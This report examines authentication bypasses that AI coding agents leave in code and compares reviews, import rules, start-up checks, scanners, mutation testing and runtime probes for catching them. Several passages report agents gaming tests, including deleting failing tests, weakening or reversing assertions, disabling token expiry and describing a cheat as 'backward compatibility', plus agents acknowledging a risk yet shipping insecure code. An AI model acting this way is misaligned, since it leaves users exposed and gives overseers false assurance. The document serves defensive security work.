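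*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. These contributors are also less likely to know that a helper function in the repository is a stub.

Reviewers seem to take more care when a change is obviously about security. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and descriptions of more than 33,000 pull requests by coding agents for security terms and identified 1,293 as security-related. Maintainers took longer to review these than the agents' other pull requests and merged a smaller share. But an agent that weakens a login while adding an invoice export will probably title its pull request "Add invoice export",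 so reviewers may not give the login change that extra attention.

### Flaws that passed both the tests and an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer, like a human one, can wrongly assume that a patch is secure because its tests pass. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem et al., 2026) studies "silent failures", which are patches that pass the available tests but are still insecure.

The researchers gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, the software that organises a model's work. In 85 tasks, the framework had to write a secure version of a short piece of insecure code. In the other 65, it had to repair a known vulnerability from a real project. Three frameworks used a single agent, and the other four divided the work among roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. All seven used GPT-4o-mini. After discarding 20 incomplete attempts, the researchers had 1,030 traces,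 each recording one framework's work on one task.

They checked every patch at four levels:

| Level | What the patch had to do |
|---|---|
| L0, syntax | Parse without errors |
| L1, function | Pass the available functional checks, including any tests |
| L2, static security analysis | Pass a scan by Bandit, a security tool for Python, with no high-severity findings |
| L3, exploitability | Stay below a set risk score, which rises when, for example, outside input and a dangerous operation appear together |

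Patches that passed L0 and L1 but failed L2 or L3 became candidates. A manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 candidates as silent failures. In 39 of those, the agent had added a relevant protection but left a plausible way to attack the program.

Of the confirmed cases, agents left out a necessary protection in 82, introduced a new vulnerability in 52, and wrote a protection that was too weak in 36. The most common single failure, with 42 cases, was keeping a dangerous operation that was already in the code. In one example, the agent had to repair a program that built a shell command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables, but the program still ran the command in the same unsafe way. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. A reviewer would see the changes around the flaw and could easily assume that the agent had fixed it.

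Ten of the 170 cases were hardcoded secrets, such as signing keys, tokens and passwords. Bai and colleagues say these secrets are particularly easy to overlook because the login or session code around them was often correct. The invoice service's `"dev-secret"` most closely matches this group. In another four cases, the agent left an insecure default unchanged, such as a debug flag or a default password. The classification has no separate category for authentication stubs, so the study doesn't show how many there were.

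The frameworks with several roles produced 115 of the silent failures. Three patterns account for 87 of these, and in all three the flaw got past a reviewer role:

- In 31 cases, the planner left out a security requirement, the engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer didn't object.
- In 29 cases, the failure to protect the program properly began in the architect's design.
- In 27 cases, the design introduced a new vulnerability, often through extra files such as configuration templates.

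One planner, for instance, split a task into reading a file and formatting the response, but didn't say that users should have access to only one folder. The engineer wrote code that accepted any path, and the reviewer approved it because it did everything in the plan. An agent could approve the invoice export in the same way, because the code does create and download exports.

The study counts only flaws that survived to the final patch, which excludes any that a reviewer caught and the engineer repaired. The figure of 87 out of 115 therefore doesn't measure how often AI reviewers miss flaws.

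The results also come from a small model released in 2024, much weaker than the models in current coding agents. All the tasks were in Python, and few resembled work on a large repository. The researchers chose tasks partly to find more examples of rare failures, so 170 out of 1,030 isn't an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary work. The reviewer role used the same model as the engineer, usually without extra security instructions, so it is roughly comparable to the people in *Less is More* who received no prompt.

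### AI reviewers that read the whole repository

A stronger model with access to every file has an advantage over a person who reads only the diff. It can follow `current_user` into `accounts.py` and find the stub, which a scanner that searches for known patterns may miss. It can also compare the functions in `exports.py` and find the one without a login check. But it can't read the production value of `EXPORT_LOGIN` if that is in a repository it can't open.

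Deng and colleagues' audit of vibe-coded applications shows that this can work well. After the first filtering, 56% of the agents' remaining candidate flaws proved exploitable. Some of the other 44% may have been real mistakes that an outsider couldn't reach. Outside experts who checked a sample found nothing that the agents had missed, but each application got four full audits, far more than a company would normally run for one pull request.

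Like people, models seem to notice more flaws when asked to look for them. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, models usually found the flaw in their own code when asked about bugs, but rarely mentioned it otherwise. Asking a model who can call each new function may therefore work better than asking it for a general review of the pull request. A false explanation can also mislead a reviewing model, as happened when Claude Opus 4.1 described a cheat as "backward compatibility".

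For AI review in ordinary use, coverage is much easier to measure than accuracy. He and colleagues report that AI reviewers covered 84% of the company's pull requests, but not how many flaws they caught or how many of their comments were false alarms. They note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such reviewers. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. Checking is sensible, but it uses some of the time that AI review is supposed to save, and a reviewer who sees many false alarms may start to dismiss the comments too quickly.

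A correct review comment doesn't guarantee that the bypass gets removed. In DryRun's experiment, a scanner reviewed each pull request, but Codex's finished web application still contained a temporary token bypass. In tests by Deng and colleagues, agents repeating tasks sometimes acknowledged a risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. People can also read a warning and still approve the change because the release is due.

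The repair can also be incomplete. Suppose an AI reviewer points out that `current_user` is a stub, and the company asks an agent to fix it. The agent connects the real login, the 21 tests pass again, and the reviewer marks the comment as resolved. `create_export` now refuses strangers if `EXPORT_LOGIN` is on, but `download_export` still gives the file to anyone who guesses its number.

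## Which checks on source code and builds stop the bypass before release?

An automated check runs on every change, however busy the reviewers are, and it can read files and settings that the diff leaves out. But each check examines only one thing, such as the import statements, the production settings or the quality of the tests, so a bypass that one check catches can pass all the others.

### Keeping test code out of the application

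The simplest rule forbids production code to import test code. Import Linter, a tool for Python projects, reads such rules from a configuration file:

```ini
[importlinter]
root_packages =
    invoices
    tests

[importlinter:contract:no-test-code]
name = The service must not import test code
type = forbidden
source_modules =
    invoices
forbidden_modules =
    tests
```

In CI, the tool reads the service's import statements and fails the build if one leads to the test folder. Bazel, Google's build tool, has a similar setting called `testonly`. It won't build a production program that depends on anything marked `testonly`.

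An import rule can't find a stub that an agent writes directly into `auth.py`, because nothing imports it from the tests. DB-GPT's mock user function was in production code, so this rule would have missed it. An agent can also satisfy the rule without removing the bypass, by moving `fake_admin` into the application's folder.

Compiled languages offer a stronger separation, called conditional compilation, which leaves the test code out of the finished program. In Go, a programmer can put a build tag at the top of a file:

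```go
//go:build testauth

package auth

func CurrentUser(r *http.Request) User {
	return User{ID: "1", Role: "admin"}
}
```

The compiler includes the file with the fake login only if the build command sets the `testauth` tag. A second file starts with `//go:build !testauth` and contains the real login function. An ordinary build contains only the real login, so no request or setting can turn on the fake one.

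A build tag is safer when it leaves the fake out by default. If the fake's file starts with `//go:build !production`, every build includes the fake unless somebody sets the `production` tag. If only one package's tests need the fake, putting it in a file whose name ends in `_test.go` is safer than using a tag, because Go leaves those files out of ordinary builds without anyone having to set a tag.

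In Rust, the compiler includes code marked `#[cfg(test)]` only when it builds that package's own tests. Tests in a separate package can't use this code, so programmers often put shared test code, such as a fake login, behind an optional feature such as `test-utils`. Rust's build tool, Cargo, normally builds a dependency once, with every feature that any part of the program enables. If another package's configuration enables `test-utils`, the release can therefore include the fake login.

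Python has no equivalent step, but a team can leave the test folder out of the package and start the finished package in CI. If production code imports from the test folder by mistake, the package crashes in CI, before anyone deploys it.

Google's *OWASP category* page for Android developers similarly says that developers should limit test and debug functions to staging builds and never include them in production components. Marking such a component as private isn't enough, because someone with full control of a phone may still be able to run it.

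### A service that refuses to start

Unlike these separations, a start-up check can verify the production settings, because it runs on the production server and reads the values the service is about to use.

Django's `manage.py check --deploy` command warns, among other things, if debug mode is on, or if the secret key has fewer than 50 characters or begins with `django-insecure-`, the prefix Django gives keys it generates for new projects. Django doesn't run these checks when the web server starts, so the team has to run the command with the production settings. Because these problems count only as warnings, the command still reports success unless the team adds `--fail-level WARNING`. Django won't start with an empty secret key.

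Django's check knows nothing about a flag that the team invented, such as `SKIP_LOGIN`, unless the team adds a check for it. The invoice service could do this in `create_app`, which every start-up file has to call:

```python
def create_app(check_login=get_current_user):
    if settings.ENVIRONMENT != "test":
        problems = []
        if settings.SKIP_LOGIN:
            problems.append("SKIP_LOGIN is on")
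        if len(settings.SIGNING_SECRET or "") < 32:
            problems.append("SIGNING_SECRET is missing or too short")
        if check_login is not get_current_user:
            problems.append("the login checker is a replacement")
        if problems:
            sys.exit("Refusing to start: " + "; ".join(problems))
    ...                                    # create the application
```

The first condition tests the converted value, so it stops the service even when nobody has set `SKIP_LOGIN` and Python has turned the default text "false" into true. The second stops the fallback to `"dev-secret"`, which has ten characters. The third would have stopped the invoice service after the fourth commit, when `wsgi.py` called `create_app()` and got the fake administrator by default.

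`ENVIRONMENT` should default to "production". Even then, a colleague who copies the test server's settings to production will turn off the whole check. The check also can't verify that `get_current_user` works correctly. If an agent has replaced the function's body with a line that returns an administrator, the third condition still holds and the service starts. Nor will the check detect a hardcoded token or the `X-Test-Mode` header, because both are in the code and no setting controls them.

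Refusing to start is most useful for secrets. HMRC's *Handling secrets*, an engineering standard from the UK's tax authority, forbids secrets in source code and recommends supplying them at deployment. Whether a team adds production secrets during deployment is also an assessment question in OWASP SAMM, a model for measuring the maturity of an organisation's software security. A team that follows this advice can still forget to supply a secret. When one was missing, LightRAG logged a warning and kept running with its public default. Exiting instead prevents a service from running with a key that strangers know.

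### Rules that search the source code

Static analysis examines source code without running it. Many tools first parse the code into a tree of functions, conditions and values, then look for patterns in the tree. In Semgrep, a rule for the always-true validator can be quite short:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: validator-always-true
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This check accepts every input.
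    patterns:
      - pattern: |
          def $CHECK(...):
              return True
      - metavariable-regex:
          metavariable: $CHECK
          regex: .*(valid|verify|auth|login).*
```

This rule finds the stubbed `token_is_valid`, regardless of the comment above `return True`. It misses `return bool(token)`, which accepts any non-empty string, and GPT-5's object that equals every string. A broader rule would find more of these bypasses but also flag more harmless functions.

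Hardcoded tokens are easier to catch because most security scanners already check for them. Bandit flags a comparison such as `token == "test-admin-token"` because the variable's name suggests a credential. It rates the finding as low severity, so a CI job that fails only on higher-severity findings will let it through. The same rule misses `os.environ.get("SIGNING_SECRET", "dev-secret")` because the string is passed to a function instead of being assigned directly to a variable.

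A plain text search may be the best tool for finding unfinished logins, such as the sign-in route Deng and colleagues found with a `TODO` comment in place of a password check. Searching the files that handle logins for "TODO", "FIXME" and "for now" would probably have found many of the 50 forgotten obligations they reported, along with some irrelevant comments.

A rule that detects a missing login check is much harder to write. A scanner can find every call to `current_user`, but `download_export` never calls it. Many functions, including the login page, properly have no login check, and others rely on middleware in a different file. To report the missing call, a rule would have to identify which functions need a login and determine whether anything else already protects them.

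Agents sometimes leave checks unconnected. In one case described by Deng and colleagues, an agent wrote a function to check API keys and applied it to a new group of routes, but left 11 older routes open. The researchers attribute 110 flaws to changes like this, which an agent makes in one place but not everywhere they're needed. In DryRun's experiment, as Help Net Security reports, every finished codebase contained rate-limiting middleware, but no agent had connected it to the application. A search for the middleware's name would have found it in every codebase, even though none of the applications used it.

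*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) says that pattern-based rules cannot detect missing authorization checks. That is true of general rules, but a team that knows its own design can write a narrower one, such as requiring every function in `exports.py` with a `request` argument to call `current_user`. In tests for *SAGA* (2026), custom rules raised the share of vulnerabilities found by Semgrep, Bandit and Joern to 72–81%. But the researchers wrote most of the rules for one known vulnerability each, and Bandit's rules also flagged about 96% of the safe cases. A rule for `exports.py` would be more precise, but someone has to think of it before an agent omits the check.

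### How much scanners find in AI-written code

Few scanners check for access-control problems. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static security analyzers, found 12 that check for improper access control, compared with 32 that check for SQL injection.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human judgement. CodeQL stores a program in a database and can follow data from one function to another. The comparison used 1,080 pieces of Python code that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each designed around one type of weakness. One reviewer labelled all the samples and a second labelled a tenth of them. The reviewers found the weakness in 39% of the samples.

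| Tool | Vulnerable samples it flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools agreeing | 30% | 76% |

Flagging samples at random would have been correct 39% of the time, so Semgrep's 52% is a modest improvement. Semgrep classed 60% of the samples as secure, close to the human reviewers' 61%, because it raised nearly as many false alarms as it missed flaws. GPT-4o is an old model, but these figures reflect the scanners more than the model. They cover many kinds of weakness, with no separate result for authentication.

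*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) examined 654 Python files, out of 1,355, in which the scanners Bandit and Semgrep had reported nothing. A language model suggested weaknesses in those files, and a second agent using the same model tried to exploit them in an isolated container. It succeeded in 83 of the 654 files (12.7%). Six of the confirmed weaknesses were missing authorization, a class that neither scanner had reported in any of the 1,355 files.

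The 12.7% is a poor guide to ordinary projects. Most of the confirmed cases came from one benchmark of deliberately risky code, and on the most realistic of the three sources the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses. The model was also small and checked its own suggestions. But the researchers tested only the weaknesses it suggested, so they may have missed others.

Conventional scanners had their worst result on real applications. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source projects, with a median of 220 routes per project. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the flaws. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings on the vulnerable versions, but only 66 were in the right place, and none described the flaw.

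Both scanners do have authorization rules, which check for a framework's usual guard, such as a line that requires a login, but that isn't enough to judge a route. In one example from Duarte and colleagues, a route requires a login and then returns whichever invoice the caller requests. This is a serious flaw if each invoice belongs to one account, but correct behaviour if all users share their invoices. A rule written in advance can't distinguish between these two kinds of application.

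The researchers' own tool, ABSENTIA, uses a language model to list an application's routes. For each route, the model writes down what the code should guarantee and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. For 17 of these, it correctly did not report the flaw after the developers had fixed it. The same model found only 3 flaws when the researchers simply told it to audit the repository. It usually stopped early, using an average of 59 of the 200 turns allowed.

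This suggests that an AI audit should work through a list of routes, which would eventually take it to `download_export`. But a second model confirmed only 51% of ABSENTIA's findings, so somebody would have to sort through many false alarms. The benchmark also covers only what logged-in users can do beyond their permissions, not broken authentication, and it doesn't show whether an AI wrote the code. None of these studies gives a detection rate for authentication stubs.

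### Why secret scanners ignore "test-token"

Secret scanners search a repository for credentials. AWS's *WKLD.04* lists several common scanners, including Gitleaks, detect-secrets and TruffleHog. Scanners recognise some credentials by format, because many companies start their keys with a fixed prefix. They may also measure how random the characters in other strings look.

The usual measure is Shannon entropy. If a character makes up a share *p* of the string, it contributes −*p* log₂ *p*, and the scanner adds up the contributions of all the different characters. In "test-token", the letter "t" appears three times in ten characters, "e" appears twice, and five other characters appear once each:

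0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 5 × 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 2.65 bits per character

The default entropy threshold in detect-secrets for ordinary text keys is 4.5 bits. A random 40-character key usually exceeds that, but "test-token" is far below it, and "test-admin-token" reaches only about 3.3. A string needs at least 23 different characters to reach 4.5, so short tokens like these always fall below the threshold.

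A lower threshold would flag many ordinary words and file names. Some scanners also look for suspicious variable names, which would help with `SIGNING_SECRET = "dev-secret"`. Others test whether a credential works on the service that issued it, but they would miss "test-admin-token" because no outside service issued it.

A team can start all its test credentials with the same unusual text, such as `TESTONLY_`, and fail the build if the finished package contains it. Django's `django-insecure-` prefix works similarly. The check works only if the agent uses the prefix, and an agent trying to get a test to pass may invent its own string.

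### Breaking the validator on purpose

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would detect a bypass. A tool makes a small change to the program, called a mutant, and runs the tests. A test that fails has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, which means no test depends on the changed code.

For the invoice service, the most useful mutant replaces the body of `token_is_valid` with `return True`. The table shows the results that four tests of `delete_invoice` would give for this mutant and for a second one, in which `get_current_user` returns an administrator.

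| Test | Expected status | `token_is_valid` always returns true | `get_current_user` returns an administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator from a test double | 204 | 204, passes | 204, passes |
| Administrator with a genuine token | 204 | 204, passes | 204, passes |
| Viewer with a genuine token | 403 | 403, passes | 204, fails |
| Forged token with the role "admin" | 401 | 204, fails | 204, fails |

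The first three tests alone don't catch the always-true validator. They include a real token and a refusal, but CI would still pass if an agent removed the signature check. The fourth test catches that change. At Scope3, a mutant in the real authentication function would have survived all the original authentication tests, because they tested an imitation of it.

Mutation testing is best run before the agent starts work, so that the improved tests are in place when it reaches the login code. PIT, a mutation tool for Java, has a standard change that makes a true-or-false method always return true, but it skips methods that already do so, because the mutant would be identical to the original. If an agent has already stubbed the validator, this change therefore reports nothing.

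Mutation testing can also make a hardcoded token look well tested. Suppose an agent adds `"test-admin-token"` to get one test through. A mutant that alters the string will make that test fail, and the tool will count the mutant as killed. The same happens with a test that sends `X-Test-Mode`. Killed mutants show that the tests depend on the mutated line, which in both cases is part of the bypass.

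The main drawback of mutation testing is that it is slow, because the tool has to rerun the tests for each mutant. Limiting it to `auth.py` and the middleware keeps the run time manageable, and a surviving mutant would matter most in those files.

Tests help only if the agent doesn't tamper with them. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that agents make CI pass by deleting failing tests, weakening assertions or mocking the code a test is meant to check. It recommends that people write the authentication tests by hand, including cases such as expired tokens, and that CI flag any change that deletes tests or reduces the number of assertions. It also suggests CODEOWNERS, a file that names the people who must approve changes to particular paths. These are sensible precautions, but the cheat sheet gives no figures on how well they work. A flag for deleted tests or assertions would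 miss an edit that only changes what a test expects, such as the assertion that Sonnet 3.7 reversed in one of the impossible tasks. It would also miss a stub in `auth.py`, because the existing tests pass without being edited.

### What the OWASP standard requires

OWASP also publishes the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of requirements for web applications. Version 5.0.0 came out in May 2025, according to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. OWASP advises people to include the version when they cite a requirement, since the numbering changes. Five of the requirements apply directly to these bypasses:

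| Requirement | What it asks for | Bypass that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| v5.0.0-6.3.4 | No undocumented ways to log in | Hardcoded token, `X-Test-Mode` header |
| v5.0.0-9.1.1 | A valid signature on a token before the service accepts its contents | Always-true validator |
| v5.0.0-13.3.1 | No secrets in source code or build files | Hardcoded signing key |
| v5.0.0-13.4.2 | Debug modes off in production | Test-mode flag |
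| v5.0.0-15.2.3 | No test code or development functions exposed in production | Mock user function |

The standard describes how the application should behave and mostly leaves the method of checking to the team. In a talk on version 5, Yardeni (2026) suggests basing unit and integration tests on the requirements. Requirement 9.1.1 can be turned almost directly into the forged-token test. Requirement 6.3.4 is harder to test, because a test can try only the authentication paths its author knows about. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) reports a similar limit in its automated tools, which could find hardcoded secrets and debug flags in source code but not flaws that depend on what the application is meant to do. The researchers wrote their own scripts to test for forged tokens and missing expiry times.

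### The checks against the four bypasses

The table assumes that the team has set up each check as described above, including the forged-token test.

| Check | Mock function that returns an admin | Hardcoded token or key | Always-true validator | Test-mode flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import rule | Only if the function is in the test folder | No | Only if the validator is in the test folder | No |
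| Conditional compilation | Only if the function is in a test-only file | Only if the token check is in a test-only file | Only if the validator is in a test-only file | Only if the code that reads the flag is in a test-only file |
| Start-up refusal | Only if it replaces the login checker under another name | Missing or short signing key, but not a token in the code | No | Server setting, but not a request header |
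| Static rules | With a rule for fixed users | Direct comparison, but often not a fallback value | If the body is just `return True` | With a rule for the flag's name |
| Secret scanning | No | Long random strings and known formats | No | No |
| Mutation testing, run beforehand | Yes, through the viewer or forged-token test | No | Yes, through the forged-token test | Only if the flag is on during the tests |

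## Which checks on the running system reveal the bypass?

A tester can check whether the invoice service refuses strangers by sending it requests it should refuse. These requests, or probes, test the code, the settings and the start command together, so they can reveal a login turned off by a value in a repository that no reviewer opened.

### Testing with production settings

CI runs the service with its own settings, which teams often choose to make testing easier. The invoice team might set `SKIP_LOGIN=true` in CI so that the tests don't need a login server. The tests would then never call `get_current_user`, so they would pass whether or not that function worked. A test that checks that a forged token gets status 401 would always fail with this setting, so somebody might mark it as skipped.

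Production may also use different keys or a different start-up file. A change to the production start command disabled the invoice service's login, while all 20 tests kept passing. The probes should therefore target the package customers will use, started with the production command and settings.

Pynt's *Authentication Bypass Tests* calls it "a very common case" for developers to disable token validation for testing and then ship the change. Pynt sells tests for this problem and gives no figures for how often this happens.

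### Six probes for the invoice service

All six kinds of probe try to delete invoice 999999999, which doesn't exist. This service returns 204 even when there is nothing to delete, so the tester can see that a request got through without losing any data. In outline:

```python
probes = [
    ("no credential",      {},                                 401),
    ("wrong signing key",  bearer(sign(ADMIN, random_key())),  401),
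    ("expired token",      bearer(LAST_WEEKS_ADMIN_TOKEN),     401),
    ("viewer",             bearer(log_in("probe-viewer")),     403),
    ("administrator",      bearer(log_in("probe-admin")),      204),
]
for headers in collect_from("tests/"):     # tokens, headers and flags
    probes.append(("from the tests", headers, 401))

for name, headers, expected in probes:
    reply = requests.delete(SERVICE + "/invoices/999999999", headers=headers)
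    if reply.status_code != expected:
        print("FAILED:", name, reply.status_code)
```

The table gives the status codes for a correct service, the four bypasses, and a service that refuses everyone. Bold marks a wrong code.

| Probe | Correct service | Mock user function | Always-true validator | Hardcoded token | `X-Test-Mode` header | Refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credential | 401 | **204** | **500** | 401 | 401 | 401 |
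| Admin token signed with the wrong key | 401 | **204** | **204** | 401 | 401 | 401 |
| Expired admin token | 401 | **204** | **204** | 401 | 401 | 401 |
| Tokens and headers from the test files | 401 | **204** | **500**, or **204** for a JWT | **204** for the right token | **204** for the right header | 401 |
| Viewer's genuine token | 403 | **204** | 403 | 403 | 403 | **401** |
| Administrator's genuine token | 204 | 204 | 204 | 204 | 204 | **401** |

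A request sent without a credential reveals the mock user function, and would have revealed the one in DB-GPT. It also reveals a server-side flag such as `SKIP_LOGIN`, even if the tester doesn't know the flag exists. A start-up check catches only the flags that someone listed.

With the always-true validator, the same request gets status 500 because the validator accepts the empty token and the service then crashes when it tries to read the claims. The stranger doesn't get in, but a tester who counts every error as a refusal would miss this sign of the bypass.

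Each probe should differ from a genuine request in only one way, so the expired token needs a valid signature. The easiest way to get one is to log in, save the token and wait for it to expire. This probe matters because an agent whose test fails on an expired token may set PyJWT's `verify_exp` option to `False`. The service would still refuse a token signed with the wrong key, but it would accept a stolen token even after its expiry time.

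The genuine login is included to catch a service that can't load its public key. Such a service refuses everyone, so it would pass the checks in the first four rows.

Another useful probe, based on Pynt's list, is an unsigned token. An old version of jwt-simple, a JavaScript library, didn't make the caller specify the expected signing algorithm, so an attacker could write "none" as the algorithm in the token's header, leave out the signature and get in. The invoice service accepts only RS256, so it should return 401 for an unsigned token.

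### Why a bad-token test misses a hardcoded token

Many test suites check that the login works by sending a token like `"invalid-token"` and expecting a 401. A service that accepts `"test-admin-token"` passes this test, because its real check still rejects other bad tokens.

Sending more invalid tokens barely improves the chance of finding the bypass, because this service accepts only one of the roughly 8 × 10²² strings of 16 lowercase letters and hyphens. If an agent added the token to make a test pass, the test has to send it, so the string is probably in the test files.

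The tester can search those files for `Authorization` values, unusual header names, parameters such as `debug=1` and signing keys. If the tests contain a signing key such as `"dev-secret"`, the tester has to use it to sign a new administrator token, because sending the key itself as a token would prove nothing. The search should also cover configuration files, build scripts and test scaffolding, where Bai and colleagues found vulnerabilities that agents had introduced. It should include older commits too, since someone may have deleted the test and left the bypass.

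If a hardcoded token is long and random and appears only in a file the tester can't read, no realistic number of probes will find it. A secret scanner with access to that file is more likely to find it.

### Probing apps built by Claude Code and Codex

*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) compares the two agents using similar probes. Ong and Vikati's company, Amplifying, studies the choices coding agents make. Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 and Codex ran GPT-5.4, and both models are now several releases old.

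Each agent built the same web application by following six prompts in sequence. The prompts asked for:

1. registration and login, with a valid token required for all of the application's "jobs"
2. file uploads
3. search
4. administrator routes that return 403 to ordinary users
5. signed messages from an outside service, and job sharing
6. production settings, including a refusal to start without a signing secret

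The agents did this three times in each of two frameworks, FastAPI (Python) and Next.js 14 (TypeScript), for a total of 12 sessions. They had full permissions and a local database. A script started each finished application, created an administrator and an ordinary user, and ran 33 tests with curl, a command-line program that sends web requests. Every test had a fixed pass condition, so no language model had to judge the results.

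Twenty-five tests checked stated requirements. The agents passed these shares of them:

| Agent | FastAPI, each session | Next.js, each session | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 96%, 96%, 96% | 60%, 92%, 68% | 84.7% |
| Codex | 92%, 92%, 92% | 56%, 88%, 80% | 83.3% |

The framework mattered much more than the agent. Ong and Vikati report a gap of 23 points between frameworks, but that figure is for Claude Code alone. The gap for Codex was 17 points, and the average of the two is 20. They attribute about half the gap to six tests that are easier in FastAPI because it supplies parts the agents had to write themselves in Next.js. Their table also marks all six Next.js applications as failing a functional check, so some of the security tests may have failed only because features didn't work.

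Ong and Vikati also give results by category, combining both frameworks:

| Category | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Admin access control | 94.4% | 100% |
| Authentication and sessions | 94.4% | 80.6% |
| Production configuration | 90% | 80% |
| Verification of signed messages | 80% | 90% |
| Search and injection | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| File upload | 66.7% | 83.3% |

The authentication category has six tests. Three of them try a request without a token, an expired token and access to another user's job. The other three cover duplicate registration, password storage and the source of the signing secret. Over six sessions each, Claude Code failed 2 of 36 tests and Codex failed 7. Some of Codex's failures may be harmless, but the report is inconsistent about them. One passage attributes Codex's lower FastAPI score to the format of its stored passwords, but according to another, this format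 passes the test.

In at least two sessions, Codex wrote its own code for signing and checking JWTs. The Python version didn't check which algorithm the token specified, and Ong and Vikati warn that an attacker could specify "none". This is dangerous only if the code uses the algorithm specified in the token, since a function that always computes the same kind of signature would reject an unsigned token. Sending the running system an unsigned token that specifies "none" would show whether it accepts one.

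The remaining eight tests covered protections that weren't mentioned in the prompts. Claude Code passed 41.7% and Codex 39.6%. No application slowed down repeated login attempts, and nine of the 12 accepted a one-character password.

Four static tools, including Bandit and Semgrep, found nothing in any session. Nuclei, an automated scanner for running applications, identified only the server software of the FastAPI applications. Tests written with the application's requirements in mind revealed the problems. Ong and Vikati mention missing login guards among these problems but don't say how many there were.

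Three sessions per agent and framework are too few for a reliable rate, as the spread from 60% to 92% shows. The study also provides little evidence about test-only bypasses, because its prompts asked for a login, the agents had everything they needed to build one, and none of the reported tests sent tokens or headers from the agents' own test files.

### Finding every route

The probes can find an open route only if it is on the list of routes to test. A good place to start is a running application's registered routes, which many web frameworks can print. Some frameworks also publish an OpenAPI file, a machine-readable description of the routes. FastAPI does this by default, and both agents left the file public in their FastAPI applications, where attackers could use it too. Server logs can add paths that have received requests but aren't in the file.

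Each route on the list should return 401 to a request without a credential, unless the team has marked it as public, as it would the login page and a few others. A new route then fails the check until someone protects it or marks it as public. The invoice export is a separate application, so it needs its own list. `download_export` would fail the check even if the tester guessed a wrong export number, because it would return 404 instead of 401.

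Scanners that discover pages on their own can miss important ones. In tests for *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), the scanner ZAP found an SQL injection on the customers' login page but missed one on the administrators' page. According to the paper, such misses typically happen because a scanner never finds the page or because its detection rules are too limited.

Source code can reveal some routes that tests of the running system miss. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suspected Until Inspected* that dynamic testers cover only the routes they manage to exercise. Their tool, FLINT, uses a language model to list the routes in the source code and drops any name that doesn't match real code. FLINT assumes that authentication works and looks for users who can reach each other's data, so it wouldn't detect a stubbed login. But a list made this way could show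 which routes to probe.

### How well automatic scanners detect a missing login

Ready-made tools can generate many of these probes. Their main difficulty is distinguishing a route that is missing its login check from one that is meant to be public, since the two look identical.

The difficulty is clearest in AuthREST, a tool that Corradini, Ceccato and Ghafari (2025) describe in *Automated Testing of Broken Authentication Vulnerabilities in Web APIs with AuthREST*. It records a series of successful requests, repeats them with slightly altered tokens, then repeats them with no token. *W* is the set of routes that accept an altered token, and *N* is the set that accept no token. The tool assumes that everything in *N* is public and reports the rest:

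*V* = *W* − *N*

Suppose the invoice service has 12 protected routes and two public ones. With an always-true validator, all 14 accept an altered token whose claims are still readable, but only the two public routes work without a token, so AuthREST reports the 12 protected routes. With a mock user function, all 14 routes work both with an altered token and without one, so *V* is empty and AuthREST misses the more dangerous of the two bypasses. Corradini and colleagues could try this test on only one real API, where it found no vulnerabilities, so its detection rate is unknown.

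EvoMaster, a fuzzer (a program that generates large numbers of varied requests), has two rules for callers without credentials. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026), in *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*, explain how they work:

- **Anonymous modifications.** The tool flags a route if a stranger can change or delete something there. It would flag `delete_invoice` behind a mock user function, but not a route that lets strangers read every invoice, because reading may be public.
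- **Ignored anonymous callers.** The tool flags a route that refuses some callers with credentials but accepts a caller with none. A mock user function never refuses anyone, so this rule wouldn't detect it.

EvoMaster found the fault in every run on small programs with one planted fault each. Neither rule flagged anything in eight deliberately vulnerable applications, but Sahin and colleagues hadn't checked whether those applications contained faults the rules could find. Across 36 existing APIs, the first rule raised an average of 20.8 flags per full round of tests. According to the researchers' tables, 18.9 of those were in APIs that have no login.

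The second rule raised 11.1 flags. Sahin and colleagues describe two of these in detail. They couldn't tell whether the first was a vulnerability, and in the second, the request failed but the API still returned status 200.

There seems to be no published detection rate for missing authentication in real applications. The available rates are for flaws that let users exceed their permissions:

- **BACFuzz** found 16 of 17 known flaws in PHP applications, according to Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2025), in *BACFuzz*. The researchers added code to the applications that recorded their database queries, so the tool could see more than an outside tester can.
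- **BACScan** works only from outside. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BACScan*, report that it found 35 of 44 known flaws, or about 80%.
- **MAPTA**, a team of AI agents that attacks web applications, solved 83% of the broken-authorization challenges in a standard set, as David and Gervais (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*.

These results are much better than those of the two static scanners that Duarte and colleagues tested, which found none of 30 access-control flaws. But the applications were different, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from testing a running system.

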